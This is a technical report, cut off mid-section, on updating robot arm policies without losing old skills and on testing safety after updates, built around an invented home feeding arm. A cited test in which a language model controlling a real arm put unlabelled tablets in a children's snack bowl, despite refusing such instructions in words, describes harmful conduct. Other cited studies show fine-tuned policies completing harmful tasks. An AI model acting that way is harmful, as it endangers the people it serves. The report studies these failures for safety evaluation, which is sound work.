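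Replaying stored examples half the time protected the old tasks best but made the new task harder to learn, so Zhu and colleagues chose 20%. Frequent replay doesn't make up for a memory that covers too little. When Chen and colleagues doubled the number of old examples in each update without storing any more, the robot still took the bowl to the cabinet. The policy's output changed 22 to 68 times as much on frames outside the memory as on stored frames from the same recordings.

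Some tasks need more replay than others. When Zhu and colleagues alternated single-arm and two-armed tasks, learning a single-arm task reduced performance on the two-armed ones, apparently because training suppressed the idle arm's movements. They raised the replay share to 30% and drew two-armed examples twice as often. Backward transfer over all ten tasks was then −2.7.

Changing the movement scale for a new task can break old skills. A policy usually outputs numbers between about −1 and 1, which software converts to real distances. If 1 stands for 10 cm, an output of 0.5 moves the gripper 5 cm. If an engineer changes the scale so that 1 stands for 4 cm, the same output moves it only 2 cm, and the movements in every old skill fall short. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by keeping the first task's scale throughout. That works only if the first task includes large enough movements,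 so a home robot should keep the manufacturer's scale.

Storage space is a minor obstacle. Zhu and colleagues' 4,000 recordings take up 35 GB, or about 9 MB each. The choice of which moments to store matters more. *PHASER* (2026) selects examples by phase of the movement instead of treating every frame alike, which should help keep brief but critical moments, such as letting go of a cup, in the memory.

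### Penalties, adapters and reinforcement learning

A weight penalty discourages changes to weights that matter for old tasks. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

new-task loss + λ Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where *F*ᵢ estimates how important weight *i* is to the old tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the toy policy, both weights matter equally for the cup. With λ and both importances set to 1, training stops at weights of 7.5 and 4, which leaves the gripper 1.5 cm too low for the door and 1.5 cm too high for the cup. The penalty holds back *w*₁ but gives no reason to lower *w*₂, which would have solved the problem.

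Giving each new skill its own adapter protects old skills more directly, because training can't alter them. The system then has to switch on the right adapter. *CLARE* (2026) does this automatically and reports forgetting of −2.9% on a real robot, which means the old tasks improved slightly. It assumes the base policy has already learned from a large and varied set of robot demonstrations.

Automatic selection doesn't always work well. In *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested AtomicVLA, which trains specialised parts of the network for different skills, on ten simulated tasks. Its success rate averaged 28.6%, and it failed completely on five tasks. Ordinary replay averaged 70.2%. Their own method reached 83.2% by combining replay with two adapters, a fast one for the new task and a slow one that learns only from old examples and the previous policy's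 outputs. On a real arm, the method learned five tasks in sequence and ended with a success rate above 80% on each.

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than imitation. Imitation trains the policy to copy the demonstrator's movements, even ones it was very unlikely to make. The form of reinforcement learning that Hu and colleagues used makes successful movements more likely, but only those the policy already produces, so it tends to change the policy less.

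In simulated tests, a VLA trained by reinforcement learning with a single shared adapter learned five tasks in turn with almost no forgetting, without replaying data from earlier tasks. Performance on earlier tasks fell 78.7 points when imitation learning replaced reinforcement learning, and 40.9 points without the adapter. Replacing the VLA with a small network cut average success from about 67% to 13%.

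However, the policy already succeeded in 56–83% of attempts on average before practice, and it then practised each task 5,120 or 10,240 times. If the arm opened the cupboard door six times a day, it would need more than two years to reach even 5,120 attempts. Practice on a real robot can still cause some forgetting, as it did in Su and colleagues' tests.

In *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) train the policy without physical practice. For each recorded moment, the policy generates eight possible action chunks. A formula scores each chunk by how closely it matches the demonstrator's movement, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The team taught a real arm four tasks in turn, using 20 demonstrations of each new task and five stored demonstrations of each old one. Forgetting was 6.1 points, compared with 18.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. This is the more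 realistic option for a home because the arm doesn't have to move during training, but the team has tested it only on policies that output actions as discrete units.

| Method | Test | Loss on old tasks | Loss in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty with imitation | π0; simulation; 10 tasks | 60.8 points | 69.6 without the penalty |
| Weight penalty with reinforcement learning | Simulation; 5 tasks | 0.7 points | 0.3 without the penalty |
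| One adapter per task with reinforcement learning | Same 5 tasks | 0 | 0.3 with one shared adapter |
| Reinforcement learning, shared adapter | Same 5 tasks | 0.3 points | 78.7 with imitation |
| Scored action chunks and replay | Real arm; 4 tasks | 6.1 points | 18.3 with ordinary fine-tuning |

The penalty also made new tasks harder to learn. Under reinforcement learning, the final success rate was 66% with the penalty and 81% without it. For GR00T trained by imitation, forgetting rose slightly with the penalty on one group of tasks and fell slightly on another.

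### Twenty skills in one home

Suppose the arm in the invented case has to learn to open the sticking cupboard. The most cautious choice is a separate adapter that the system switches on only when the user selects that skill by name. The other 20 skills then run on the same weights as before, so nobody has to store examples to protect them.

The engineers need replay if they want one set of weights for everything, for instance so that practice with one door helps with others. They then need stored examples of every skill that uses the changed weights, including skills that seem unrelated to the cupboard. In Zhu and colleagues' study, replay even beat training on all the single-arm tasks at once, scoring 97.2 against 82.6 for the same number of training steps.

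| Skills | Particular risk | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the same cupboard, putting a cup inside | The scene looks the same, so the new goal may take over | About 25 recordings each, with the door open and shut |
| Fetching, carrying, pressing switches | General damage from shared weights | About 25 each, in different light and with different wording |
| Opening the window once a month | Nobody notices the loss for weeks | About 25, however rarely the user needs it |
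| Feeding, giving drinks, wiping the face | Even a small change could hurt the user | Nothing for this update; keep these skills on weights that it can't change |

The figure of 25 recordings per skill comes from Zhu and colleagues' largest memory and is a starting point, not a proven minimum. If three of the 20 skills involve the face, the other 17 need 425 recordings, or about 4 GB. A technician doesn't have to drive the arm through all of them, because the robot can record its own successful runs while the old policy still works, and somebody can check them before they go into the memory.

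Rarely used skills need a guaranteed share of the memory. In 30 days, this arm makes 2,700 approaches to the user's face. If it also does 300 other tasks and opens the window once, a memory of 500 recordings chosen at random would have only about a one-in-six chance of including the window. The system also shouldn't delete a skill's examples just because the user hasn't needed it lately, since a user who keeps the window shut all winter may still need the arm to open it in June.

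If 20% of training goes to old examples, split equally between skills, four old skills get 5% each, but 17 get only about 1.2% each. Zhu and colleagues' longest sequence had ten tasks, so it is unclear whether 20% would be enough for 17. An engineer could raise the share to 30% and give more of it to any skill that gets worse.

### When the original training data are missing

The arm arrives with its trained weights but usually without the recordings used to train them. Fine-tuning on new data alone can badly damage old skills. In simulated tests, *RECALL* (2026) fine-tuned a policy only on new recordings of how to recover from errors, and the policy then succeeded 56.4% of the time on the tasks it was supposed to retain. With the old data mixed in, it succeeded 95.6% of the time. The policy trained without old data had kept the original movement scale, so keeping the scale fixed is not enough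 by itself to preserve old skills.

One substitute is the old policy itself. Chen and colleagues keep a frozen copy as a teacher. They take images from the new task, pair them with old instructions, and train the updated policy to give the same output as the teacher:

total loss = replay loss + difference from the teacher's output

For the cupboard, training would include pictures of the cupboard paired with the instruction "bring me the cup". The target would be the movement the old policy would have made for that instruction, not the demonstrator's door-opening movement. In simulation, combining this method with a small replay memory kept the bowl near the stove when the instruction named the stove.

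A teacher probably can't fully replace stored examples. In He and colleagues' ten-task test, an older method that copied the previous policy's outputs without replaying any old data averaged 7.8%, the same as training with no protection against forgetting. The new policy also learns the teacher's mistakes, and the teacher's outputs may be of little use for images unlike those it was trained on.

Another idea is generative replay, in which a second network generates examples of the old tasks. *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) describes versions for image classification and industrial sensor data. Robot training would need generated images and movements that match each other precisely, so using a few real recordings is safer.

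If shared weights have to change, a home installer could record every existing skill before the update, use the old policy as a teacher for the new one, and keep the recordings and old weights afterwards. The manufacturer could instead run the training on its own servers, where it can mix the home's recordings with the original data. Zhu and colleagues needed eight data-centre graphics cards to retrain all of π0.5's weights, so a full update would probably have to happen outside the home.

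## Keeping safe behaviour safe after an update

An arm can keep all its old skills through an update and still become more dangerous. Tests of task success may miss this safety drift, and their scores may even rise with it, because an arm that has learned to close a cupboard more reliably will also close it more reliably when somebody's hand is in the way. The studies below took place in simulation or in laboratories, and none mentions a disabled user.

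### New skills also serve harmful instructions

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired tasks that need almost the same movement but differ in whether they do harm, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They fine-tuned π0 on the harmless tasks only and ran it on a real arm 100 times for each instruction. They used a soft mannequin as the baby, a power strip with no power and an unlit cigarette. They also trained a second version with an equal number of refusal examples, in which the arm starts a harmful task, approaches the objects and then returns to its resting position.

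| Pair of tasks | Harmless version, no refusal examples | Harmful version, no refusal examples | Harmless version, with refusal examples | Harmful version, with refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaners | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
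| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The first version was fine-tuned without any harmful instructions, but it completed the harmful tasks almost as often as the harmless ones. Adding refusal examples cut harmful completions from 39.6% to 0.4%, or 2 in 500 trials, while success on the harmless tasks stayed similar.

Refusal examples are clearly worth adding, but they don't teach a robot to recognise danger in general. In simulation, π0 still completed 4% of the harmful tasks after training on them, mostly where the harmful and harmless versions looked alike. A fork approaching an open mouth looks much like one approaching a closed mouth, so a feeding arm would probably need many examples of both, recorded with a dummy head.

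A low success rate at harmful tasks may also just reflect clumsiness. In the simulated outlet task, π0 without refusal examples completed the harmful version in 44% of attempts but got to just before completion in 80%. With a steadier grip, it might have completed many of the attempts it failed.

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 91 simulated household scenes. Fine-tuning on demonstrations without hazards raised the rate of harm from 2.0% to 13.8% for π0, from 19.0% to 34.6% for π0.5 and from 1.1% to 11.0% for OpenVLA. The original policies had seemed safer mainly because they could rarely do the tasks.

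Harm was most common when the instruction sounded ordinary and only the camera image showed the danger, such as "close the microwave" when a cat is in the door's path. The fine-tuned π0.5 caused harm in 50.3% of those episodes. A technician who teaches the arm to close a cupboard should therefore include some recordings in which a dummy hand is in the way and the arm waits.

Language models have a related problem: they can lose safe behaviour after fine-tuning on harmless data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this loss as a kind of forgetting, which methods such as replay might prevent. But most robot policies have never learned to refuse, so replaying their old examples can't restore a refusal.

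### Demonstrations rarely show waiting or stopping

A demonstration normally starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, so the policy gets hardly any examples of keeping still. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six fine-tuned policies an empty instruction in simulation. All six started moving in every one of 200 episodes, and five of them completed some task in 30.5–94% of episodes.

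Some developers delete the parts of a demonstration where the arm isn't moving, which is risky for feeding. A technician can usefully cut the pauses for switching joystick modes, but should keep the pause where the demonstrator waited for the user to open their mouth.

Putting "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction did not stop any of the six policies from moving. Jang and colleagues also trained a policy to hold still by replacing 15% of its training instructions with empty or meaningless ones. The policy no longer completed tasks when given such instructions, but only one of three training runs kept the arm reliably in place, and the policy still started moving when the instruction was impossible. It is safer to have separate software handle the waiting and start the approach only after the user signals that they are ready.

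A policy that has learned not to start a forbidden task may still fail to stop safely partway through it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let a policy begin a forbidden task in simulation and then handed control to a version trained not to do it. Some versions that never turned on a stove when they had control from the start turned it on every time they took over midway. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle the arm was holding.

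After further training on permitted tasks alone, the policy still completed the forbidden tasks nearly 100% of the time. Training it to hold its position and grip from any point in the task cut completion to 1.3%, with no dropped objects. But if the fork is already in the user's mouth, the arm may need to withdraw it gently instead of holding still.

A spoken "stop" should also bypass the policy. Jiang, Cao and colleagues point out in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) that a successful policy may be inferring its task from the scene instead of following the instruction. In one *LangForce* (2026) experiment, a policy trained without instructions succeeded at 44.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. "Stop" may have little effect if it reaches the arm only as a new instruction to a policy that infers its task from the scene.

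### More activity can mean more violations

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026) fine-tuned policies on simulated demonstrations that all followed written safety rules, such as not lifting a jar before closing its lid. Violations then fell from 22.3% to 17.5% of attempts for π0.5, but rose from 16.7% to 23.8% for π0.

The study counts a violation only after the arm has touched an object that matters to the task, which it calls engagement. The overall rate is therefore

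violation rate = engagement rate × violation rate among engaged attempts

Each policy made 600 attempts before fine-tuning and 600 afterwards.

| Policy | Engaged attempts | Attempts with a violation | Risk per engaged attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, before | 338 | 100 | 30% |
| π0, after | 575 | 143 | 25% |
| π0.5, before | 248 | 134 | 54% |
| π0.5, after | 502 | 105 | 21% |

Before fine-tuning, π0 engaged 56.3% of the time and had a 29.6% risk when it did, giving an overall risk of 16.7%. After fine-tuning, the overall risk rose to 23.8% (95.8% × 24.8%) because π0 engaged 1.7 times as often, even though it was slightly safer each time. For π0.5, engagement doubled, but the risk fell by more than half.

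In a home, the extra activity may come from the user. Suppose someone asks for four drinks a day, and one in 500 involves a bad approach. An update halves the risk to one in 1,000. Because the arm now works better, the user asks for 12 drinks a day, so a bad approach happens about every 83 days instead of every 125. The update may still be worthwhile, since the user gets three times as many drinks, but they should know both figures before deciding.

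Task success is a poor guide to changes in safety after an update. After fine-tuning, π0 and π0.5 completed 32.0% and 31.8% of tasks, but their violation rates differed by six percentage points. Across the four fine-tuned policies, 6–21% of successful attempts broke a rule.

Adding the safety rules to the instructions during both training and testing had mixed results. For π0.5, it raised the share of engaged attempts without a violation from 61% to 74% on jar tasks, but lowered it from 70% to 62% on stacking tasks. Violation rates in simulation are also poor predictors of those on a real arm. In 12 matched comparisons, Peng and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.09), although task success in simulation correlated strongly with real task success (r = 0.91).

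### Limits outside the learned weights

A safety filter can enforce hard limits that are written by engineers rather than learned, and retraining the policy leaves those limits unchanged. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter on a real robot that played air hockey, using a method called ATACOM. The robot had to keep its tool on the table's surface, avoid hitting the table with its arm and stay within its joint limits.

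The team fine-tuned Octo, a general pretrained policy, on safe demonstrations and tested several checkpoints. The robot stayed within its limits at every checkpoint with the added module, but broke them without it, and the violations grew as training continued. The robot also scored more often with the module, so the module didn't make it too cautious to play.

The module calculates

*a*_safe = ψ(*a*, *s*, *g*)

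where *a* is the policy's proposed action, *s* is the state of the robot and *g* is the set of limits. Each limit is a formula whose value must stay at or below zero. To keep a fork at least 5 cm from the user's eyes, for example, an engineer could write

*g* = 5 cm − distance from the fork to the eyes

Roughly speaking, when the fork reaches the boundary, the module removes the part of the movement that would cross it. If the policy commands 3 cm a second towards the eyes and 4 cm a second along the boundary, the module keeps only the movement along the boundary.

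For a feeding arm, such a module would need to know:

- the position and speed of every joint, and how each command changes them
- the size and shape of the arm and its tool, so a longer spoon requires new settings
- every limit as a smooth formula, which Tölle and colleagues admit can be demanding to write for a particular scene
- where the user's head is and how fast it might move

The last item makes feeding much harder than air hockey, because a head moves and the table doesn't. In feeding, the limit is only as reliable as the system that tracks the head. The air-hockey test shows that retraining need not weaken hard limits, but not that this module could make feeding safe.

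### Harms that motion limits can't detect

A robot arm can move safely and still deliver the wrong thing. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) ran a small test in which GPT-6 Astra, without fine-tuning, directly controlled a real arm. The safety software limited only speed and position. When told to put vitamins in a children's snack bowl, the model put unlabelled tablets there in three of five trials. It did not refuse in any of the 15 trials across three hazardous tasks.

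When Grover instead asked the model whether it would carry out each instruction, it refused all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. Grover ran this check only on recorded images, not during live control. Still, asking one question before the arm moves is an easy precaution, and it could help catch the wrong food if the model also receives a list of the user's allergies.

Such a check can also miss hazards. A vision-language model that Chen and colleagues used as a safety judge caught every electrical and fire hazard in their test but none of the threats to property. It also took about three seconds to answer. A fork moving at 10 cm a second travels 30 cm in that time, so the check has to finish before the fork begins its approach.

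| Harm | Why motion limits don't prevent it | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong food, such as yoghurt for someone with a milk allergy | The path, speed and force are all normal | A fixed list of allergies that separate software checks before the arm picks up food |
| Bad timing, such as a bite while the user is still swallowing | The fork is within its limits but arrives too soon | A signal from the user before each approach |
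| A startled user | The arm may cause a spasm without touching them | An approach that the user can see coming, and a question afterwards about how it felt |

### What to recheck near a person

After every update, a technician can run the following checks on the old and new versions, using a dummy head that measures force and keeping everyone out of the arm's reach.

| Behaviour | How an update might change it | What to check |
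|---|---|---|
| Approach speed | The new demonstrator drove the arm faster | Highest speed in the last 10 cm before the mouth |
| Stopping distance | The arm moves faster, or the policy reacts later because its action chunks are longer | How far the fork travels after a stop signal, and after the dummy head moves |
| Contact force | The policy has learned to push harder, perhaps on a sticking door | Highest force on the dummy's lips and teeth |
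| Response to "stop" | The policy resumes the task or drops what it holds | Signal "stop" at the start, midway and just before contact, using the user's own input device |
| Refusal | A new skill also serves harmful instructions | Try harmful instructions, and ordinary ones in dangerous scenes, with harmless stand-ins; count near misses |
| Waiting for readiness | Training contained too few pauses | Give no instruction, then request a bite but withhold the "ready" signal; the arm should not approach |

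If the update changed weights that several skills share, the checks should cover every skill that brings the arm near a person, even if the update was only meant to improve how the arm opens a cupboard door.

The technician should compare the results with fixed limits as well as with the previous version, because small changes add up. If each of five updates makes the approach 10% faster, its speed rises from 10 cm a second to about 16 cm a second, even though no single change looks alarming. With the reaction time and braking from the earlier spoon example, the stopping distance nearly doubles, from 1.5 cm to 2.9 cm.

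## Testing an updated policy before it goes near the user

A technician should test an updated policy in four stages, each closer to real use, and keep the user out of the arm's reach for the first three. Trying the update at lunch is a poor safety test, because even a policy with a dangerous fault will usually complete 30 bites without the fault appearing.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
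|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay on recorded data | Large changes in the movements that the policy proposes | What happens once the arm's own movements change the camera images |
| 2. Simulation of the home | Dangerous behaviour in scenes that nobody would set up for real; often, which version is better | True failure rates; exact contact forces |
| 3. Real arm with an empty chair or dummy head | Forces, stopping distances, camera and motor faults | Comfort, swallowing, and spasms that the arm itself provokes |
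| 4. Supervised use at reduced speed | Whether the timing and the approach suit the user | Rare failures, and faults that appear only at full speed |

A bad result at any stage is enough to reject the update, but recordings and simulations miss too much for good results in the first two stages to justify accepting it.

### Replaying recordings

In the first stage, the motors stay off. The technician gives the old and new versions of the policy the same stored camera images and compares the movements they propose. A computer can compare thousands of moments this way, including some from real meals.

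Developers often also calculate the action error, which is the average difference between the policy's movements and a demonstrator's on recordings kept out of training. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared this error with the results of 930 trials on a low-cost arm that had to put a ball in a basket. The type of policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. The arm usually stayed in its resting position, a failure that demonstrations can't expose because the demonstrator always moves.

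The error was no better for telling copies of the same policy apart. Four copies of a small VLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations, started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials, although their errors differed by only about 1%. In the trials where this VLA's arm did start moving, a lower error went with a higher success rate.

An arm that won't start is only a nuisance. But replay also can't test how the policy handles any other situation missing from the recordings, including dangerous ones such as a fork that has drifted towards the user's cheek.

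### Simulating the home

A physics simulator calculates movement and contact from object shapes and weights that somebody has to enter. A learned world model predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the arm's commands.

Recent physics simulators are fairly good at ranking policies. *X2Real* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores after carefully matching the simulator to the hardware. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897, which is encouraging for feeding because most food is soft. *DREAM* (2026) comes closest to simulating one particular home, since it rebuilds the scene where the robot will work. With one exception, policies succeeded 7 to 14 percentage points less often in the rebuilt scene than in the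 real one, but their ranking stayed the same.

The results for world models conflict. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models against a physics simulator, and the best reached only 0.597. Rerunning the simulator itself gave 0.942, so chance explains little of the gap.

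A difference in method may explain much of it. In the first study, the world model received each policy's full action sequence, apparently taken from the real trials, and only had to predict the outcome. In the second, the policy had to react to images the world model generated, so errors could build up. An update that has never run on the arm has no real action sequence, so its test would resemble the second study.

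World models also tend to miss failures. Zhang and colleagues changed the position, angle or size of objects by small amounts that made a policy much less reliable. In 95.2% of comparisons, the world models underestimated the change in success rate. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20° cut success from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of just 20 points. A technician relying on these models might conclude that the user can put their cup down at any angle.

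Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, gave world models sequences of movements that had already failed. One model rated about 80% of the failures in a set of simulated tasks as likely successes. For a real arm moving a cup, a model trained only on successes predicted a success-like ending for 90% of the failures. Adding failed attempts to the training data cut this to 33%. In the simulated tasks, adding failed attempts also raised the share of successes wrongly rated as failures from 31% to 38%.

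World models are more useful for finding dangers than for ruling them out. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a search for unsafe behaviour in edited pictures of a robot's workspace. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. The team then set up the scene with props, and the real robot did the same. A technician could similarly add a breathing tube or a visiting child to a picture of the user's kitchen. However, the simulated episodes last only eight seconds, and the simulation of contact with small objects is still unreliable.

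*Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* (2025) describes a physics simulation of a spoon and a soft head with a moving jaw, which measures the peak force and the total force over a bite. The simulation assumes the rest of the body keeps still, so it would need sudden movements added for a user who has spasms.

None of these correlations can establish that a policy is safe enough for feeding. A simulator can correctly rank a policy that works 40% of the time below one that works 80% of the time, yet be unable to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. Violation rates in simulation may not carry over to a real arm at all, as Peng and colleagues found when they compared the two.

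### The real arm, then the user

An empty chair is enough to check that the arm clears the armrests, the joystick and the space where the user's head would be. For skills that end at the face, the force-measuring dummy head should be in the user's own chair, at the tilts they use, with a motor to jerk it forward in imitation of a spasm. The earlier checks of speed, stopping and waiting also belong in this stage.

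Feeding a person is the last stage of testing. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) describes an older example of supervised feeding, in a laboratory with 11 able-bodied people. The robot paused after scanning and after face detection, and moved towards the person only when a supervisor confirmed. It stopped automatically if the force exceeded 3 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 grams. Both the supervisor and the participant had an emergency stop button. The user in the invented case can't press one, so they would need a switch they can operate during a bite and a caregiver with a hand on the button.

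Halving the speed from 10 to 5 cm a second cuts the stopping distance in the earlier spoon example from 1.5 cm to about 0.6 cm. But slow movement can hide a fault, such as a fork that overshoots when it brakes from normal speed. So the dummy tests should run at full speed, and the technician should raise the speed in steps once the supervised meals are going well.

### How many clean trials are enough

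If a policy fails in a proportion *p* of approaches, the chance that *n* approaches in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean trials, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be | At 90 approaches a day |
|---|---|---|
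| 30 | 9.5% | Eight or nine failures a day |
| 300 | 1% | Nearly one a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 11 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About three a year |

Each of EXPO-FT's perfect scores comes from thirty trials, which would therefore be far too few for feeding. The true failure rate may be much lower than the table's limit, but the trials haven't shown this.

Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. That is 33 days of meals, and nobody should run these trials during the user's own meals. Running them on a dummy is feasible because an approach with an empty spoon leaves nothing to pick up or put back. At 30 seconds each, 3,000 approaches take 25 hours, which the arm could spread over a few nights while the user is in bed in another room.

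The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand approaches to a head in one position under one lamp would mostly repeat the same test. Software could move the head slightly between approaches, and the technician could change the light, the tilt of the chair and the spoon between sessions.

Rerunning a failed test makes it less strict. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 approaches has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure and passing. If the technician repeats the test on the same policy after a failure, its overall chance of passing rises to 9.75%.

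### Comparing the new version with the old

An update meant to improve a skill should beat the old version at it. Ordinary statistical tests require the technician to fix the number of trials beforehand. If the technician checks after every trial and stops as soon as the new version seems better, a lucky run is much more likely to mislead them.

A sequential test allows for this repeated checking. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP. The technician chooses a maximum number of trials per version, say 50, and an acceptable risk of a false result, say 5%. STEP spreads this risk evenly, so each pair of trials can add at most 0.1 percentage points. Before testing starts, a computer works out which scores would justify stopping after each pair.

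The sequential test STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, and the saving over a fixed number of trials can be larger. In one laboratory comparison, an early version of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP would have shown that the later version was better after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. But when two policies put a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, 100 trials of each weren't enough to tell which was better. The researchers estimate that a gap of that size needs a limit of about 500. An undecided result also doesn't show that two versions are equally good, so a technician can't treat it as proof that an update left an old skill intact.

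STEP counts only complete successes. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present N-SCORE, which also uses partial progress. Each trial gets a score between 0 and 1, *r*₀ for the old version and *r*₁ for the new one. A running total *X* starts at 1, and after each pair of trials it becomes

*X* × (1 + ξ(*r*₁ − *r*₀))

where ξ is between 0 and 1. The test ends in favour of the new version when *X* reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk of error. It works like a series of bets. Someone who starts with £1 and never gets better than fair odds has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20, however often they look at their winnings.

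Suppose the task is to put a cup away, with a quarter of a point each for opening the cupboard, picking up the cup, placing it inside and closing the door. N-SCORE adjusts ξ using the results of earlier pairs, but this example keeps it at 0.8.

| Pair | Old version | New version | Multiply by | *X* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.58 |
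| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 3.01 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 4.82 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 6.74 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 8.09 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 14.57 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 20.39 |

The technician can stop after ten pairs. If only complete successes counted, the new version would have two and the old version none, and *X* would have reached only 3.24. The result shows only that the new version gets further on average. It still left the job unfinished in eight of its ten trials.

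On five real-robot tasks with up to 50 trials per policy, N-SCORE needed 286 trials in total, compared with 376 for STEP and 500 without early stopping. An older method that also uses partial progress needed 260, so the reduction seems to come mainly from scoring partial progress.

Both tests assume independent trials. At home, the technician should alternate between the two versions so that fading afternoon light affects both.

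### Why success rate is not enough

As the ManiGuard results showed, a robot can finish a task and still break a safety rule. In one simulated scene from *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is standing on the can. If it moves the can straight away, the bottle falls, but an ordinary test still records a success.

SafeStage contains 97 such tasks, each with at least one safe solution. The hazard may already be there at the start, arise during the movement, or remain afterwards, such as a bottle left too near the edge of a shelf. The results for four policies, with ordinary instructions, work out as follows:

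| | Safety requirement met | Safety requirement broken |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 9.8% | 23.9% |
| Task not completed | 20.5% | 45.8% |

The success rate was about 34%, but 71% of the successes were unsafe. Luo and colleagues built every scene around a hazard, so these figures don't predict how often an arm would cause damage in a kitchen.

A low violation rate may only mean that a policy does little. In ManiGuard, GR00T had the fewest violations in the tasks with a hazard at the end, but it completed only 10.6% of all tasks. A technician should therefore record both whether the arm completed the task and whether it committed a violation, which gives four possible outcomes. For example, if a bite reaches the mouth after the fork has knocked a tooth, the technician should record a completed task with a violation.

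Adding a general safety reminder to the instruction raised the rate of safe success only from 9.8% to 10.1%, and describing the exact hazard lowered it to 5.9%.

### What evidence carries over from other homes

Once a policy has been adapted to one user's home, no other home has quite the same combination of policy, cup, chair and user. Good results in other homes are therefore weak evidence that the updated policy will work in this one. In another of the STEP experiments, a policy for cleaning up a spill succeeded in 80% of trials with a familiar towel and mug, but in 28% with different ones.

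Averages across homes can also hide a policy that works badly in one of them. Suppose 100 arms, one per home, make 3,000 approaches each and bump a user's face 100 times in all. The average is one bump in 3,000 approaches, but if all the bumps happened in one home, that user's rate is one in 30.

Test results are easier to reuse for parts of the policy that haven't changed. If the feeding skill has its own weights, comparing file checksums can confirm that an update to the cupboard skill didn't change them. Earlier feeding tests then still apply, as long as the camera, spoon and settings are also the same. The technician only has to test the switch from the cupboard skill to feeding, because the updated skill might leave the arm in a position that feeding has never started from.

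The manufacturer can test the parts that all homes share once, rather than in each home. Suppose a separate force stop fails one time in 1,000 when it is needed, and the policy makes a bad approach one time in 1,000. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, they will fail together once in a million approaches, or about once in 30 years for this user. The calculation doesn't hold if a single fault, such as a loose cable, can disable both.

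It is tempting to skip tests when replay shows that the new version's movements have barely changed. Suppose each movement differs from the old one by at most *d*, and that a 1 mm shift in the fork's position grows or shrinks to *L* mm after the next movement. After *k* movements, the fork is at most

*d*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*k* − 1))

from its old path. For a difference of 0.5 mm and an approach of 40 movements:

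| *L* | Effect on a small shift | Largest possible distance from the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | The policy corrects it | 2.5 mm |
| 1 | It stays the same | 2 cm |
| 1.1 | It grows | 22 cm |

Nobody knows *L* for a VLA in every situation, and replay measures *d* only on recorded images. A small difference in replay is a good reason to test that update first, but not a reason to skip the test on the dummy.

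The technician has to repeat the tests that depend on this user and this room. These include tests of the changed skill, of contact with a dummy in the user's posture, and of stopping the arm with the user's own switch.

### An acceptance rule for the invented case

For this user, a face failure means contact above the agreed force, contact anywhere but the mouth, an approach without the "ready" signal, or a failure to stop. A reasonable rule for accepting an update would be:

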